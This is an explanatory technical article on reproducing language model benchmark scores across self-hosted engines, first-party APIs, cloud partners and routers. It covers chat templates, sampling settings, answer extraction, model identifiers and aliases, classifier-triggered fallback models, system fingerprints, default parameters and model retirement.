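# Reproducing language model evaluations across API endpoints and cloud platforms

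## What happens between a request and a scored answer

In a language model evaluation, a program sends a model a fixed set of questions and a grader turns the answers into a score. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, and outside testers rerun the evaluations to check them. The same model is often available from several providers. For example, a company can use Anthropic's Claude through Anthropic's own API (application programming interface, the means by which one program calls another) or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Two testers who both report a score for "Claude" may therefore have sent their questions to different machines with different software and settings. The steps between the question and the score determine whether the two scores should agree and what each tester needs to record so that others can check the result.

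A simple arithmetic question can illustrate the steps between a request and a scored answer: "A shop sells pencils in boxes of six, and Maya buys three boxes. How many pencils does she have?" GSM8K, a widely used benchmark of school arithmetic, has 1,319 test questions like this, most of them harder.

### From the question to token IDs

The evaluation script first puts the question in a list of messages, each with a role and content. A system message contains standing instructions, a user message contains the question, and the model's replies have the role of assistant. A language model works by continuing a single sequence of tokens, so it can't take the list as input directly. Tokens are the units of text in the model's vocabulary, such as whole words, pieces of words, digits, and punctuation marks.

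The chat template flattens the list into that one sequence, using special tokens to mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Templates can differ even between models with the same base. Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* shows two models built on Mistral-7B whose templates mark the user's turn quite differently. Many templates also add a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without it, a model may continue Maya's question instead of answering it.

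On a hosted API, the provider normally applies the chat template after the request arrives. When evaluators run the model themselves, the evaluation script may control whether the template is applied. *Chat Templates*, a manual page for the common open-source script lm-evaluation-harness, describes an option that applies the template and also removes the space that the script otherwise puts before the answer. Such small details can change a score. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) found that the serving program Ollama put a start-of-text token in front of prompts that they had already formatted. Removing the token raised Llama 3.1 8B's GSM8K score by 8.34 percentage points.

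The tokeniser then cuts the text into tokens and replaces each one with its token ID, an integer that stands for it in the vocabulary. "Pencils" might be a single integer for one model and two for another. The model receives only these integers, which can differ even when the request is the same. Microsoft's *Serving LLMs under Agent-lightning*, a guide for people who train AI agents, warns that serving programs interpret identical requests differently enough for the tokens to "vary substantially".

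### How the sampler picks a token

The model computes a number for every token in its vocabulary based on the sequence so far, and the software converts these numbers into next-token probabilities that add up to one. APIs that expose these probabilities usually return their logarithms, called log-probabilities. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which soon becomes too small for a computer to store accurately. Adding the log-probabilities gives the logarithm of that product and avoids the problem.

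Suppose the model has written "Maya has" and the vocabulary contains only four tokens. Real vocabularies have tens or hundreds of thousands. The second and third columns below show the model's own output, and the last three show how common settings change the probabilities.

| Next token | Probability | Log-probability | At temperature 0.5 | At temperature 2 | With top-p 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
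| 18 | 0.60 | −0.51 | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| 9 | 0.25 | −1.39 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| 12 | 0.10 | −2.30 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 24 | 0.05 | −3.00 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0 |

Temperature sharpens or flattens the distribution. For a temperature *T*, the sampler raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to one again:

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

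At *T* = 0.5 the power is 2, so the token "18" gets 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.0625 + 0.01 + 0.0025), or about 0.83. At *T* = 0 the formula is undefined, and by convention the software always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. Top-p sampling adds up the probabilities from the most probable token down, stops when the total reaches *p*, discards the remaining tokens and rescales the probabilities of those it kept. With *p* = 0.8, it keeps the first two tokens, because the first has a probability of only 0.60 and the two together have 0.85. Top-k keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens instead.

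A simple sampler then lays the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and draws a random number to choose between them. At temperature 1 with no cut-off, "18" covers the stretch from 0 to 0.60 and "9" covers 0.60 to 0.85, so a draw of 0.70 gives "9" and the answer to Maya's question is wrong. At temperature 0.5, the same draw gives "18". The seed is the random number generator's starting value, and the same seed produces the same draws.

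The seed does not fix the probabilities. Suppose the draw is 0.5999. If one server computes a probability of 0.6000 for "18" and another computes 0.5998, the two servers pick different tokens. Greedy decoding has no draw, but small differences in the probabilities can still change which token it picks when the top two are nearly tied. Each token depends on the ones before it, so one changed token can change everything after it. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) advises researchers not to treat temperature 0 as a guarantee of reproducibility. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network of governments that work on AI evaluation, notes that outputs still vary at temperature 0, for instance because providers process many customers' requests together.

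### From tokens to a score

The software appends the chosen token and runs the model again until the model produces an end-of-turn token, the text matches a stop string, or the answer reaches the output limit, which is the largest number of tokens the request allows. This limit can change a score greatly. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran the open-weight model Qwen3-8B (one whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, anyone can download) on GSM8K with greedy decoding and varied only the limit. The model scored 0.08% with a limit of 8 tokens and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024. Models that reason before they answer need even more tokens. With reasoning switched on and a limit of 256, the same model used all its tokens on reasoning, never reached an answer field, and scored 8.4%. A low score is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator also reports how many answers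 hit the limit.

Next the software decodes the chosen token IDs into text. Hosted endpoints often return only the text, sometimes after the provider has separated out the reasoning or converted a tool call into structured data. Encoding that text again doesn't always reproduce the original IDs.

Finally, the grader extracts the answer from the text. If the model wrote "Three boxes of 6 make 18 pencils, enough for 2 classes", a grader that takes the last number extracts 2 and marks the correct answer, 18, wrong. Verma applied three extraction rules to the same saved outputs. Taking the last number gave a score of 90.37%, taking the number after a fixed marker gave 87.87%, and a looser search for phrases such as "the answer is" gave 54.59%, because it sometimes picked up a number from the middle of the working. Where answers have no fixed form, evaluators often use a second language model as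 the grader, and then they have to record that model's settings and request path too.

For some multiple-choice tests, the script compares the log-probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" at the position where the answer should appear and takes the highest, instead of having the model write an answer. This works only if the API returns log-probabilities and the script reads them from the right position. In another of Verma's experiments, three sensible ways of scoring one model on a general-knowledge test gave between 75.20% and 77.20%. A fourth read the answer letter from a position where the chat template did not reliably put it, and gave 21.10%, about what guessing would score.

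### Routes, and what the evaluator can control or see

None of the scores above depends on the weights alone. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference* (2026) describes reported performance as a joint property of the model, the prompt, the evaluation script and possibly the computing environment. The useful unit to compare is therefore the served system, which is everything that shapes an answer, including the weights, any hidden instructions, filters, the sampling code, the hardware and the inference engine (the software that runs the weights). A route is the path by which a request reaches a model, and an endpoint is the specific address that receives the request, including its region if it has one. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes a model from the hosted service that customers use. It defines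 the service by eight things, including the provider, the protocol, the limit on input length and the date of measurement.

Evaluators have the most control when they host the model themselves, in an engine such as vLLM or SGLang. They choose the weights file, template, engine version and hardware, and can decide which requests run together. They can also keep the token IDs, which vLLM has been able to return since version 0.10.2, according to Microsoft's guide. But self-hosting requires open weights, which rules out most of the strongest models. Evaluators can also overlook settings they don't know exist, and Pape and colleagues had to search for Ollama's extra token.

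A first-party API is one that the model's developer runs. The evaluator picks a model identifier (the string that names the requested model), writes the messages and sets any sampling options the API accepts. The API returns text, token counts and perhaps log-probabilities. OpenAI's public API supplied log-probabilities but not token IDs when Microsoft wrote its guide. The developer can change everything else without the customer seeing it. Zhu and Zhang (2026) write in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* that "a model name is not a frozen instrument" on a shared endpoint.

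A cloud partner sells another company's model on its own platform, which adds a second company and more choices. AWS's *Claude Opus 4.7* lists American, European, Japanese, Australian and global versions of the model's identifier on Amazon Bedrock, along with service tiers that trade speed against price. "Claude on Amazon" is also ambiguous because it could mean Bedrock or Claude Platform on AWS. Anthropic's *Release notes* for November 2026 announce a feature for the Claude API, Claude Platform on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry, but do not list Bedrock.

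A router forwards each request to one of several providers. It may translate settings, retry a failed request or fall back to another provider. Unless the evaluator fixes the provider, two questions in the same benchmark can therefore go to different deployments of the model. A router or cloud platform may also ignore a setting or reject the request that contains it. OpenRouter accepts a temperature for Claude Opus 4.7 but silently ignores it. On Bedrock, the same parameter caused requests from the coding tool Cursor to fail, according to a support thread titled *Opus 4.7 not functioning on Bedrock because of Temperature deprecation / 400*.

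| Route | The evaluator sets | The evaluator can usually see | Usually hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-hosted | Weights, template, engine, hardware, sampling | Token IDs, log-probabilities, server logs | Engine defaults that nobody has checked |
| First-party API | Model identifier, messages, permitted sampling options | Text, token counts, sometimes log-probabilities and a label for the server configuration | Final token sequence, filters, engine, hardware, other requests in the batch |
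| Cloud partner | The same, plus region and service tier | Much the same, in the partner's format | The same, plus any processing by the partner |
| Router | Model name, routing rules | Text, and the chosen provider if the router reports it | Everything the provider hides, plus any translation of settings |

### Three senses of reproducing a result

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) swapped its definitions of "reproducibility" and "replication" in 2020 (*New Changes to Badging Terminology*), so older papers may use the terms the other way round. Under ACM's current definition, reproduction means that a different team gets the same result with the same experimental setup. A commercial model may have changed since the first run, and *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) concludes that repeating studies of such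 models fits neither definition properly. It is more practical to ask what has to come out the same. In *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility*, Gundersen (2020) separates an experiment's outcome, the analysis of that outcome, and the interpretation of the analysis. For a language model evaluation, these correspond roughly to the outputs, the score and the conclusion.

Repeating a run exactly means getting the same token IDs again, which debugging and forensic work can require. This kind of repeat needs by far the longest record. Verma's list includes the exact weights, tokeniser and template, the raw prompt, the versions of the engine and its supporting libraries, the hardware, the contents of the cache, the order of requests, the other requests in the same batch and the state of the random number generator. Even with all of this recorded, an exact repeat is possible but not guaranteed.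 A customer of a hosted API cannot record half of these details, but can save the outputs so that anyone can repeat the grading exactly, provided the grader is deterministic. *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM* (2026) reports that its analysis of the saved responses gives identical numbers on every rerun, but that the calls that produced them, to two dated OpenAI models at temperature 1.0, cannot be repeated bit for bit.

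Reproducing a score within error is a weaker requirement, and it is the relevant one for most published benchmark results. The outputs may differ as long as the new score falls inside the range that repeated runs would produce. If five runs gave scores between 91.8% and 92.6%, a later score of 92.1% is consistent with them, while 88% would need an explanation. The evaluator must therefore have run the test more than once to estimate the range. NAAIMES recommends keeping the full logs together with the model version, the provider, the version of the evaluation code, the prompt templates and the settings for sampling and scoring. For hosted routes, the record should also include the date because, as Pape and colleagues point out, the hidden parts can change at any time.

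Success with the other two kinds of claim does not establish that a conclusion carries over to another route. A run that repeats perfectly on one machine is no evidence about results on Bedrock. A conclusion can also hold even when the scores change. Pape and colleagues saw one model's GSM8K score vary by 16.6 points across five inference engines. Yet their five models kept the order they had under the reference software in 19 of 20 combinations of engine and benchmark. The exception involved two models with close scores.

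For this third sense, the evaluator needs records from both routes on the same questions, scored by the same grader. The records must include the result for each question and show how much each route's results vary between repeated runs. Totals are not enough, because two routes can each answer 90 questions out of 100 correctly and still differ on 20 of them. That difference matters a good deal to someone who relies on the individual answers, though hardly at all for a league table. Before seeing the results, the evaluator also has to choose an equivalence margin, which is the largest difference between the routes that would still count as unimportant.

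## Recording which model answered, where and when

A model's name in a results table rarely identifies what produced the score. The same name can refer to several releases over time, and a provider sometimes sends a request to a different model than the evaluator asked for. An evaluation script can catch most of these cases by saving six kinds of information with every call.

| Field | What to save | Failure it can expose |
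|---|---|---|
| Requested identifier | The exact string in the request | Two testers used different releases under one product name |
| Returned identifier | The model name in the response | An alias moved, or another model answered |
| Endpoint and region | Platform, address, region and, on a router, the provider | Two routes had different filters, or requests went to the wrong region |
| API and client version | Version headers, library version and the request as sent | The client dropped or changed a setting |
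| System fingerprint | The returned value, even if it is empty | The provider changed the server configuration |
| Request ID and UTC time | The ID, start and end times, number of retries | Duplicate calls, or a run that overlapped an update |

Zhu and Zhang write one record before each network call and another after it. They keep the exact request, the unaltered response, the HTTP status and the response headers, except for anything that looks like a password or key.

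### The requested identifier

A snapshot is one fixed release of a model's weights. An alias is a name that the provider can point to a different snapshot later, so an evaluator who requests the same alias in March and in June may test two different models. Only readers who know the provider's naming rules can tell whether the model name in a request refers to a snapshot or is an alias.

Anthropic changed its rules with the Claude 4.6 generation. The table compares a model from before the change, Claude Haiku 4.5, with one from after it, Claude Sonnet 5. The formats come mainly from Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*. The OpenRouter names come from *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether models driving a tractor will spend fuel to avoid running over animals.

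| Route | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude API | `claude-haiku-4-5-20251001` | `claude-sonnet-5` |
| Claude API, alias | `claude-haiku-4-5` | None |
| Amazon Bedrock, base identifier | `anthropic.claude-haiku-4-5-20251001-v1:0` | `anthropic.claude-sonnet-5` |
| Amazon Bedrock, US inference profile | `us.anthropic.claude-haiku-4-5-20251001-v1:0` | `us.anthropic.claude-sonnet-5` |
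| Google Cloud | `claude-haiku-4-5@20251001` | `claude-sonnet-5` |
| OpenRouter | `anthropic/claude-haiku-4.5` | `anthropic/claude-sonnet-5` |

The date in Haiku's identifier, 1 October 2025, specifies the snapshot. Sonnet 5's identifier has no date but, like `claude-sonnet-4-6`, names one fixed snapshot. Anthropic promises not to update the weights or configuration of an existing identifier and gives each new version a new one. Older identifiers in the same undated format, such as `claude-sonnet-4-5`, are instead aliases for the model's most recent dated snapshot.

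Researchers have been confused about which model identifiers are aliases. Brazilek and colleagues call `claude-sonnet-5` a "bare" alias. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), a survey of what AI companies publish about changes to their deployed models, gives `claude-sonnet-4-6` as an example of an alias in one passage but correctly describes that generation's identifiers as immutable in another.

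The snapshot behind a true alias does change. According to the late-2025 version of Anthropic's *Models overview*, Anthropic typically pointed an alias to a new snapshot within a week of its release. An evaluation that ran during that week could have mixed answers from two snapshots under one name.

A fixed snapshot is also only one part of the served system. Anthropic warns that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around the weights can change, occasionally with minor effects on behaviour. If customers notice a difference under the same identifier, it considers an infrastructure update the most likely cause.

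Other developers also mix fixed and moving names. OpenAI offers dated snapshots such as `gpt-5-2025-08-07` alongside the undated `gpt-5`. Google's documentation, as Abraham and Bucknall quote it, describes an auto-updated Gemini alias that "always points to the latest stable model". DeepSeek kept the name `deepseek-chat` through ten documented releases in nineteen months. The same OpenAI model can also behave differently on Microsoft's Azure, because Azure by default applies content filters that OpenAI's own API does not have. This difference isn't visible in the model identifier, so the record also has to include the API or cloud platform used.

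An evaluator should request a fixed snapshot wherever the provider offers one and copy its identifier from the provider's current list. Deriving one platform's identifier from another's is unreliable. For example, Bedrock's identifier for Claude Opus 4.6 ends in `-v1`, but the one for Claude Sonnet 4.6 does not.

### The returned identifier

Most responses also include a model name. If the evaluator requested an alias, this name can show which snapshot the alias pointed to at the time. When Zhu and Zhang requested `gpt-4.1` from OpenAI, the model name in every response was `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14`.

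In other cases, the API returns only the requested name. Brazilek and colleagues requested `claude-sonnet-5` and got back the same name, with no build number. They conclude that their log records the name they requested but does not identify the weights that produced the responses. Anthropic's promise that the name will always refer to the same weights partly addresses this concern. But an outsider cannot verify that promise from the response, and the returned name would stay the same if Anthropic updated a classifier or the sampling code.

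The script should nevertheless save the returned name on every call, because a different model may answer some of them. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, has safety classifiers that block some requests about cybersecurity, biology and a few other subjects. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, another Claude model can usually answer a request that Fable 5 refuses. Whether one does depends on the route and the settings.

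How an evaluator handles blocked questions can change a score considerably. Suppose an evaluator gives Fable 5 a set of 100 cybersecurity questions. The classifiers block 20, and the model answers 72 of the other 80 correctly. If the blocked questions count as failures, the score is 72%. If the evaluator leaves them out, it is 90%. If the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers the blocked questions instead and gets 12 right, the score is 84%, but it measures a combination of two models.

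Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that Claude's apps switch models automatically, while API customers have to turn switching on. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes how the API marks a switch. On Google Cloud, the details depend on whether the customer uses the Claude service managed by Anthropic or the one managed by Google.

| Route and setting | When a classifier blocks the request | What the evaluator sees |
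|---|---|---|
| Claude apps, default | The app reruns the request on an Opus model, for most subjects | A notice, and the answering model's name on the response |
| Claude API, default | No other model answers | A successful HTTP response with the stop reason `refusal` |
| Claude API or Anthropic-managed Google Cloud, fallback on | The API tries another Claude model | The answering model's name and a record of each attempt |
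| Amazon Bedrock | The client has to send a second request | A refusal, then a separate response from the second model |
| Any platform, with the fallback option in Anthropic's client library | The library sends the second request | A marker in the response where the model changed |

When the API switches models, the `model` field gives the model that produced the answer. A `fallback` block in the content marks the switch, and the `usage.iterations` list records every attempt. A script should save all three, because either of the first two can fail to show a switch.

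When the API streams an answer, the `model` field may not identify every model that wrote it. The opening event, sent before the answer begins, contains the name of the requested model. If a classifier stops that model partway through, the fallback model continues the answer, and a script that reads only the opening event wrongly attributes the whole text to the requested model.

The `fallback` block can be missing in longer conversations. After a switch, the API stores the switch for about an hour and tries to send later turns straight to the fallback model. Those turns have no `fallback` block because no model refused them. The API identifies a conversation by a hash (a short code computed from the content) of its earlier messages, so an evaluator who repeats a multi-turn test within the hour could get the weaker fallback model earlier in the conversation than in the first run.

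Evaluators who want a score for one model can leave fallback off and report refusals separately. If they turn it on, they can specify the fallback model themselves. Otherwise, Anthropic chooses one based on the subject of the request and can change that choice. Anthropic currently uses Claude Opus 5 for blocked biology requests and Opus 4.8 for offensive cybersecurity.

AWS tells Bedrock customers to expect many more refusals from Fable 5 than from earlier Claude models. In AWS's example workflow, the client itself resends a refused request to Opus 4.8 as a separate call, in which Opus 4.8 is the requested model. A log that keeps only the last answer to each question would omit the refusal and make Opus 4.8 look like the evaluator's original choice.

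The UK AI Security Institute's *Fallbacks* explains that Inspect, the institute's open-source evaluation framework, logs both the requested model and the one that answered. Inspect's fallback option works only on Anthropic's own API. On Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Azure, Inspect ignores the option and gives a warning. The same script can therefore produce a score that combines two models' answers on one route and a set of refusals on another.

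By default, Inspect passes a refusal to the grader, which typically scores it zero, the same as a wrong answer. An optional setting reports an error instead. Refusals can be too common to ignore. Brazilek and colleagues left Claude Opus 5 out of their results because it gave no answer in 26.5% of its encounters with animals, and the provider reported a content filter in those cases.

### Endpoint and region

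The model identifier alone often doesn't reveal the platform. Claude Platform on AWS uses the same identifiers as Anthropic's own API (AWS, *Available models*), so a log that contains only `claude-sonnet-5` could have come from either.

Bedrock identifiers can partly indicate where a request was processed. For many Claude models, AWS requires an inference profile, which adds a prefix to the base identifier to set where AWS may process the request. The prefix `us.` keeps processing in the United States, while `global.` lets AWS choose among regions worldwide. For these models, a request with only the base identifier fails with an HTTP 400 error, according to Anthropic's *Claude on Amazon Bedrock (Opus 4.6 and earlier)*.

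The correct form of the model identifier also depends on which Bedrock endpoint the evaluator uses. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists US and global profiles for the `bedrock-runtime` endpoint. The `bedrock-mantle` endpoint takes the base identifier instead, with the region in the address. Google Cloud also offers a choice of global, multi-region and regional endpoints for Claude, according to the May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Models overview*. On a global endpoint, an evaluator can record the address that received the request but may not learn which region processed it.

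Client software can also send requests to an unexpected region. Anthropic's Python library for Bedrock reads the region from the environment variable `AWS_REGION` and otherwise defaults to `us-east-1`, in Virginia. It does not read the region from AWS's usual configuration file. An evaluator who has set Frankfurt in that file could send a whole evaluation to Virginia without noticing. The log should therefore record the region from the request actually sent.

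Safeguards can differ temporarily between routes even when the model identifier is the same. Anthropic updated Fable's biology classifier in its own apps and API on 6 August 2026, with Bedrock, Claude Platform on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry "to follow". An evaluator who compared biology answers from the Claude API and Bedrock the next day could have mistaken the different classifiers for a difference between the models.

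When a request goes through a router, the record should include the provider that ran the model. Providers may quantise the weights (store them with fewer bits per number to save memory), which can change the output. Brazilek and colleagues therefore fixed the provider for their open-weight models. Their record for DeepSeek V3.1 lists SambaNova as the provider and an 8-bit number format. For most closed models, they let OpenRouter choose the provider, so their table of routes lists only "aggregator's choice".

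### API and client version

An API can treat the same request differently depending on the version the client specifies. Anthropic uses dated headers to turn on beta features. In one of its examples, a request to Claude Sonnet 5.5 uses a reasoning setting that the fallback model, Claude Sonnet 5, does not support. With the July 2026 header, the API turns off reasoning if Sonnet 5 takes over. With the June header, the API rejects the request at the start unless the evaluator has chosen a separate setting for Sonnet 5.

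The client library can also introduce errors. In one experiment, Zhu and Zhang tried to switch off a model's reasoning, but the request that the library sent didn't include the setting. All 100 responses hit the token limit, and none contained a usable answer. The mistake would have been visible only in the request as sent, because a log of the script's settings would have looked correct.

Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, withdrew a finding because of a similar problem. An earlier version had reported that models from DeepSeek and Zhipu were inaccessible through a commercial endpoint. But Sarkar's client timed out after 60 seconds and logged slower answers as connection failures, so the models may have been accessible but slow. This is why the client's version and timeout belong in the record.

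### System fingerprint

Some APIs return a system fingerprint, a string that labels the server configuration that produced the answer. Evaluators might hope that two answers with the same fingerprint came from identical systems and so should match.

Zhu and Zhang sent the same 100 requests to four providers, five times a day on two days. Each request asked a model to rank ten candidate solutions. Two answers counted as agreeing only if they ranked all ten in the same order.

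The fingerprints were of little use for predicting agreement. Mistral and Qwen returned none. OpenAI returned 19 different values across 500 requests in one day, and its answers agreed in 85.4% of pairs with the same fingerprint and 88.4% of pairs with different ones. DeepSeek returned the same value every time, which included the build, the quantisation and a date, but only 87.9% of its answer pairs agreed. In an earlier replay test, 22 of 100 answers changed while every visible metadata field stayed the same.

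A constant fingerprint is therefore not evidence that outputs will repeat, but it can still help explain a change in scores. If DeepSeek's normally constant value changed between two runs, evaluators would have good reason to suspect a new build. OpenAI's value changed many times a day, so one more change would mean little. Zhu and Zhang tested only one model from each provider on one kind of task, so evaluators should count the values in their own runs. They should also save empty values, since a missing fingerprint could otherwise look like a logging error.

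### Request ID and UTC time

A request ID is the provider's label for a single call. The provider's staff can use it to find the call in their logs, and Anthropic asks customers to include it when they contact support about a persistent refusal.

Request IDs and times can also reveal duplicates. In one of Zhu and Zhang's experiments, two copies of their program accidentally wrote to the same folder. A round that should have contained 100 requests contained 285, and 21 questions had conflicting answers. They discarded that day's data and collected it again. The number of retries is also useful, because a script that automatically retries after a failure may save only the successful answer.

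Start and end times should be in UTC to avoid confusion over time zones and clock changes. They let a later reader compare the run with known updates. Biology tests of Fable 5 through Anthropic's API on 5 and 7 August 2026 used different classifiers, although the identifier was the same. A paper's publication date is a poor substitute because its data may be months older.

### Three levels of identity

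Zhu and Zhang propose that every evaluation report one of three levels of snapshot identity alongside its temperature and seed.

At level 0, the evaluator knows only the model's name, so the results describe the endpoint's visible behaviour during the test period and do not support claims about later behaviour.

At level 1, the provider guarantees that the identifier refers to a fixed snapshot or deployment. An evaluator can then attribute two runs with the same identifier to the same weights, but the software around those weights may have changed, and identical requests can still produce different outputs. Anthropic's current identifiers meet level 1 if the company keeps its promise.

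Level 2 requires the evaluator to host the model. The record includes a hash of the weights, the inference engine version, the hardware type and the settings that give batch invariance, meaning that an output does not depend on which other requests the server processes with it. These steps do not guarantee exact repeats. Zhu and Zhang ran one test at this level. Repeats were nearly exact when the server was quiet but much less so under load, so they recommend measuring repeatability at level 2 before relying on it.

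An evaluation reaches level 1 only if the provider promises that the model's name will always refer to the same snapshot. A date in the name is not enough, so Zhu and Zhang place their main experiments at level 0 even though they requested `qwen3.7-plus-2026-05-26`. Evaluators of closed models can usually reach level 1 at best, which is enough to compare scores between two releases but not to attribute every changed answer to a change in the weights.

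### What providers disclose

Abraham and Bucknall examined how well nine developers with their own APIs document model versions and updates. All nine offer dated or otherwise versioned identifiers, but only five document one that customers can use to pin a snapshot. Two publish a central list of which snapshot each alias currently refers to. Eight have public release notes, which cover launches and prices much better than changes to existing models.

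The researchers also tried to match each developer's published safety evaluations to the model that customers can use. OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives results for `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main`, but does not specify which dated API snapshot produced them. Anthropic came closest, stating in its report on Claude Opus 4.7 that the evaluations used the final released snapshot, although some dangerous-capability results are the highest scores from several internal versions.

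None of the nine companies gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model behind an API response is the one in the safety report. The model identifier in the response is the provider's own claim, and nothing in the response proves it. Abraham and Bucknall worked from public documents and ordinary API access, so their results cover what companies disclose, and companies may keep better records internally. One person assigned the scores, and a co-author then checked the evidence.

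The survey also covered seven companies that host models, and two of them show that more disclosure is practical. Together AI publishes the quantisation of each model it serves. Replicate identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents and keeps older versions available. An evaluator who saves that hash can later request the same deployment, so the hash is a stronger identifier than a name and a date.

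### When a model is no longer available

Even a perfect identifier doesn't help with a rerun if the provider has withdrawn the model. Between 30 May and 11 June 2026, Sarkar tested eight open-weight model variants through one commercial endpoint, measuring how often each gave the same result twice when asked to extract the structure of a prompt, such as its rules and conditions. The provider withdrew four of the eight on 15 July. By 17 August, ten of the fifteen models that Sarkar had tested, attempted or considered as substitutes were no longer available.

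Requests for the missing models returned HTTP status 410 ("gone") and a retirement date, so the withdrawals were at least clear. Someone with the weights could still host an open model, but that would be a new served system. Users of a closed model don't have even this option. Sarkar cites an earlier case in which two researchers could no longer rerun the prompts from their published study after OpenAI withdrew `text-davinci-003`.

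The model may stay available for longer through another route, because cloud partners set their own retirement dates. Abraham and Bucknall found that Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Bedrock listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. During that time, an evaluator could have repeated an earlier test on Bedrock, but any difference in score might have come from the change of route. Evaluators can reduce this problem by checking retirement dates before they choose a model. For instance, AWS's *Claude Fable 5* gives 9 June 2027 as the earliest date Bedrock will withdraw that model.

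Saving raw outputs is the best way to keep a study checkable after a model becomes unavailable. Sarkar had saved 293 individual outputs and could therefore run two checks without calling the models again, neither of which would have been possible from a table of average scores. Some models had answered the same prompt in more than one round of testing, and Sarkar recalculated the results with a different rule for combining the rounds. This changed the figures for four of the eight models and moved the overall share of perfectly repeated results by 7.1 percentage points. Sarkar also compared the saved outputs with the correct answers and found that the most consistent models were not always the most accurate.

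Some questions can be answered only by calling the model again, even if the original outputs were saved. Sarkar suspected that the 60-second timeout had caused the DeepSeek failures but could not confirm this by repeating the original requests, because the provider had withdrawn that model too.

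## Recording sampling settings, defaults and the serving software

Two evaluators who use the same model snapshot can still get different scores if their settings or serving software differ. Some settings are in the request. Others come from the provider, router or inference engine, which may also drop or change the values the evaluator sent. A good log therefore records, for each setting, the value the script sent and, where the evaluator can find out, the value the system applied.

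| Setting | Save as sent | Evidence of what the system applied |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature, top-p, top-k | Each value, or "not sent" | Rarely in the response, so usually needs a test |
| Repetition and other penalties | Each value, or "not sent" | The engine's configuration, if self-hosted |
| Seed | The value, or "not sent" | Whether repeated outputs match |
| Reasoning effort or budget | The level or number of tokens | Number of reasoning tokens |
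| Output limit | The number of tokens | Output token count and stop reason |
| System prompt | The full text | Input token count, which may reveal added text |
| Tools and output schema | The full definitions | Whether the output fits them |
| Retries and fallbacks | Timeout, retries allowed, fallback rules | Number of attempts, with the model and provider for each |

### Omitted settings

If a request doesn't specify a temperature, the API endpoint or cloud platform uses its own default, which may differ from the default on another.

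The evaluation library can also add a default before sending a request. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, found that the default temperature was 0 in lm-evaluation-harness for models behind an API, 0.5 in OpenAI's simple-evals and Groq's openbench, and 1.0 in the script OpenAI released with its open-weight gpt-oss models. Epoch AI then tried different prompts and temperatures with gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but repeated runs of a single setup varied about as much.

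Researchers often leave sampling settings out of their requests, and some papers document this well. *Orchestration reliability and failure modes of tool-using LLM agents* (2026) states that the researchers never set temperature, top-p or a seed, and that the endpoint for OpenAI's o-series models did not accept a temperature. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026) lists what each client program sent. The Azure client sent only the model name and the messages, while another client also sent an output limit of 8,192 tokens.

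*Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026), a study of clinical decisions, lists "provider default" in its settings table wherever the researchers sent no value. It also explains that they used their random seed, 20260824, to select the 50 test cases and never sent it to a model. A reader who saw only "seed: 20260824" could easily have assumed they had.

Recording a setting as "provider default" is honest but may not help someone who repeats the study a year later. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) notes that a provider may not publish its defaults and can change them without notice. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) reports each default with the date it was looked up. The default temperature was 1.0 in both Ollama's package of gpt-oss-120b and Anthropic's API. The study also ran its screening step ten times on a small test set, and each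 run flagged between 17 and 20 of 96 possible items. However, these runs used a copy of the model on Bedrock, while the main screening used Ollama, so the variation in the main run may have been different.

Setting every parameter explicitly can also cause problems. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) warns against combining temperature, top-p and top-k, because providers differ in what these settings mean and which combinations they allow. The question about Maya's pencils shows how the order in which an engine applies the settings can change the answer. The model gave "18" a probability of 0.60 and "9" a probability of 0.25. Suppose an evaluator requests a temperature of 0.5 and a top-p of 0.8. If the engine applies temperature first, "18" rises to 0.83, top-p discards everything else, and the answer is always "18". If the engine applies top-p first, it keeps both "18" and "9", and after temperature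 is applied it returns the wrong answer, "9", about one time in seven.

### Settings that a route drops or changes

By default, OpenRouter sends each provider only the parameters that the provider supports. According to OpenRouter's *Provider Routing*, evaluators can set `require_parameters` to true to exclude providers that don't support every parameter in the request. They can also list the permitted providers and turn off fallbacks. Otherwise, OpenRouter picks a provider at random for each request, favoring those that perform better, and tries another if the request fails. It considers only providers that support a response as long as the output limit, so raising the limit between two runs may change which providers answer.

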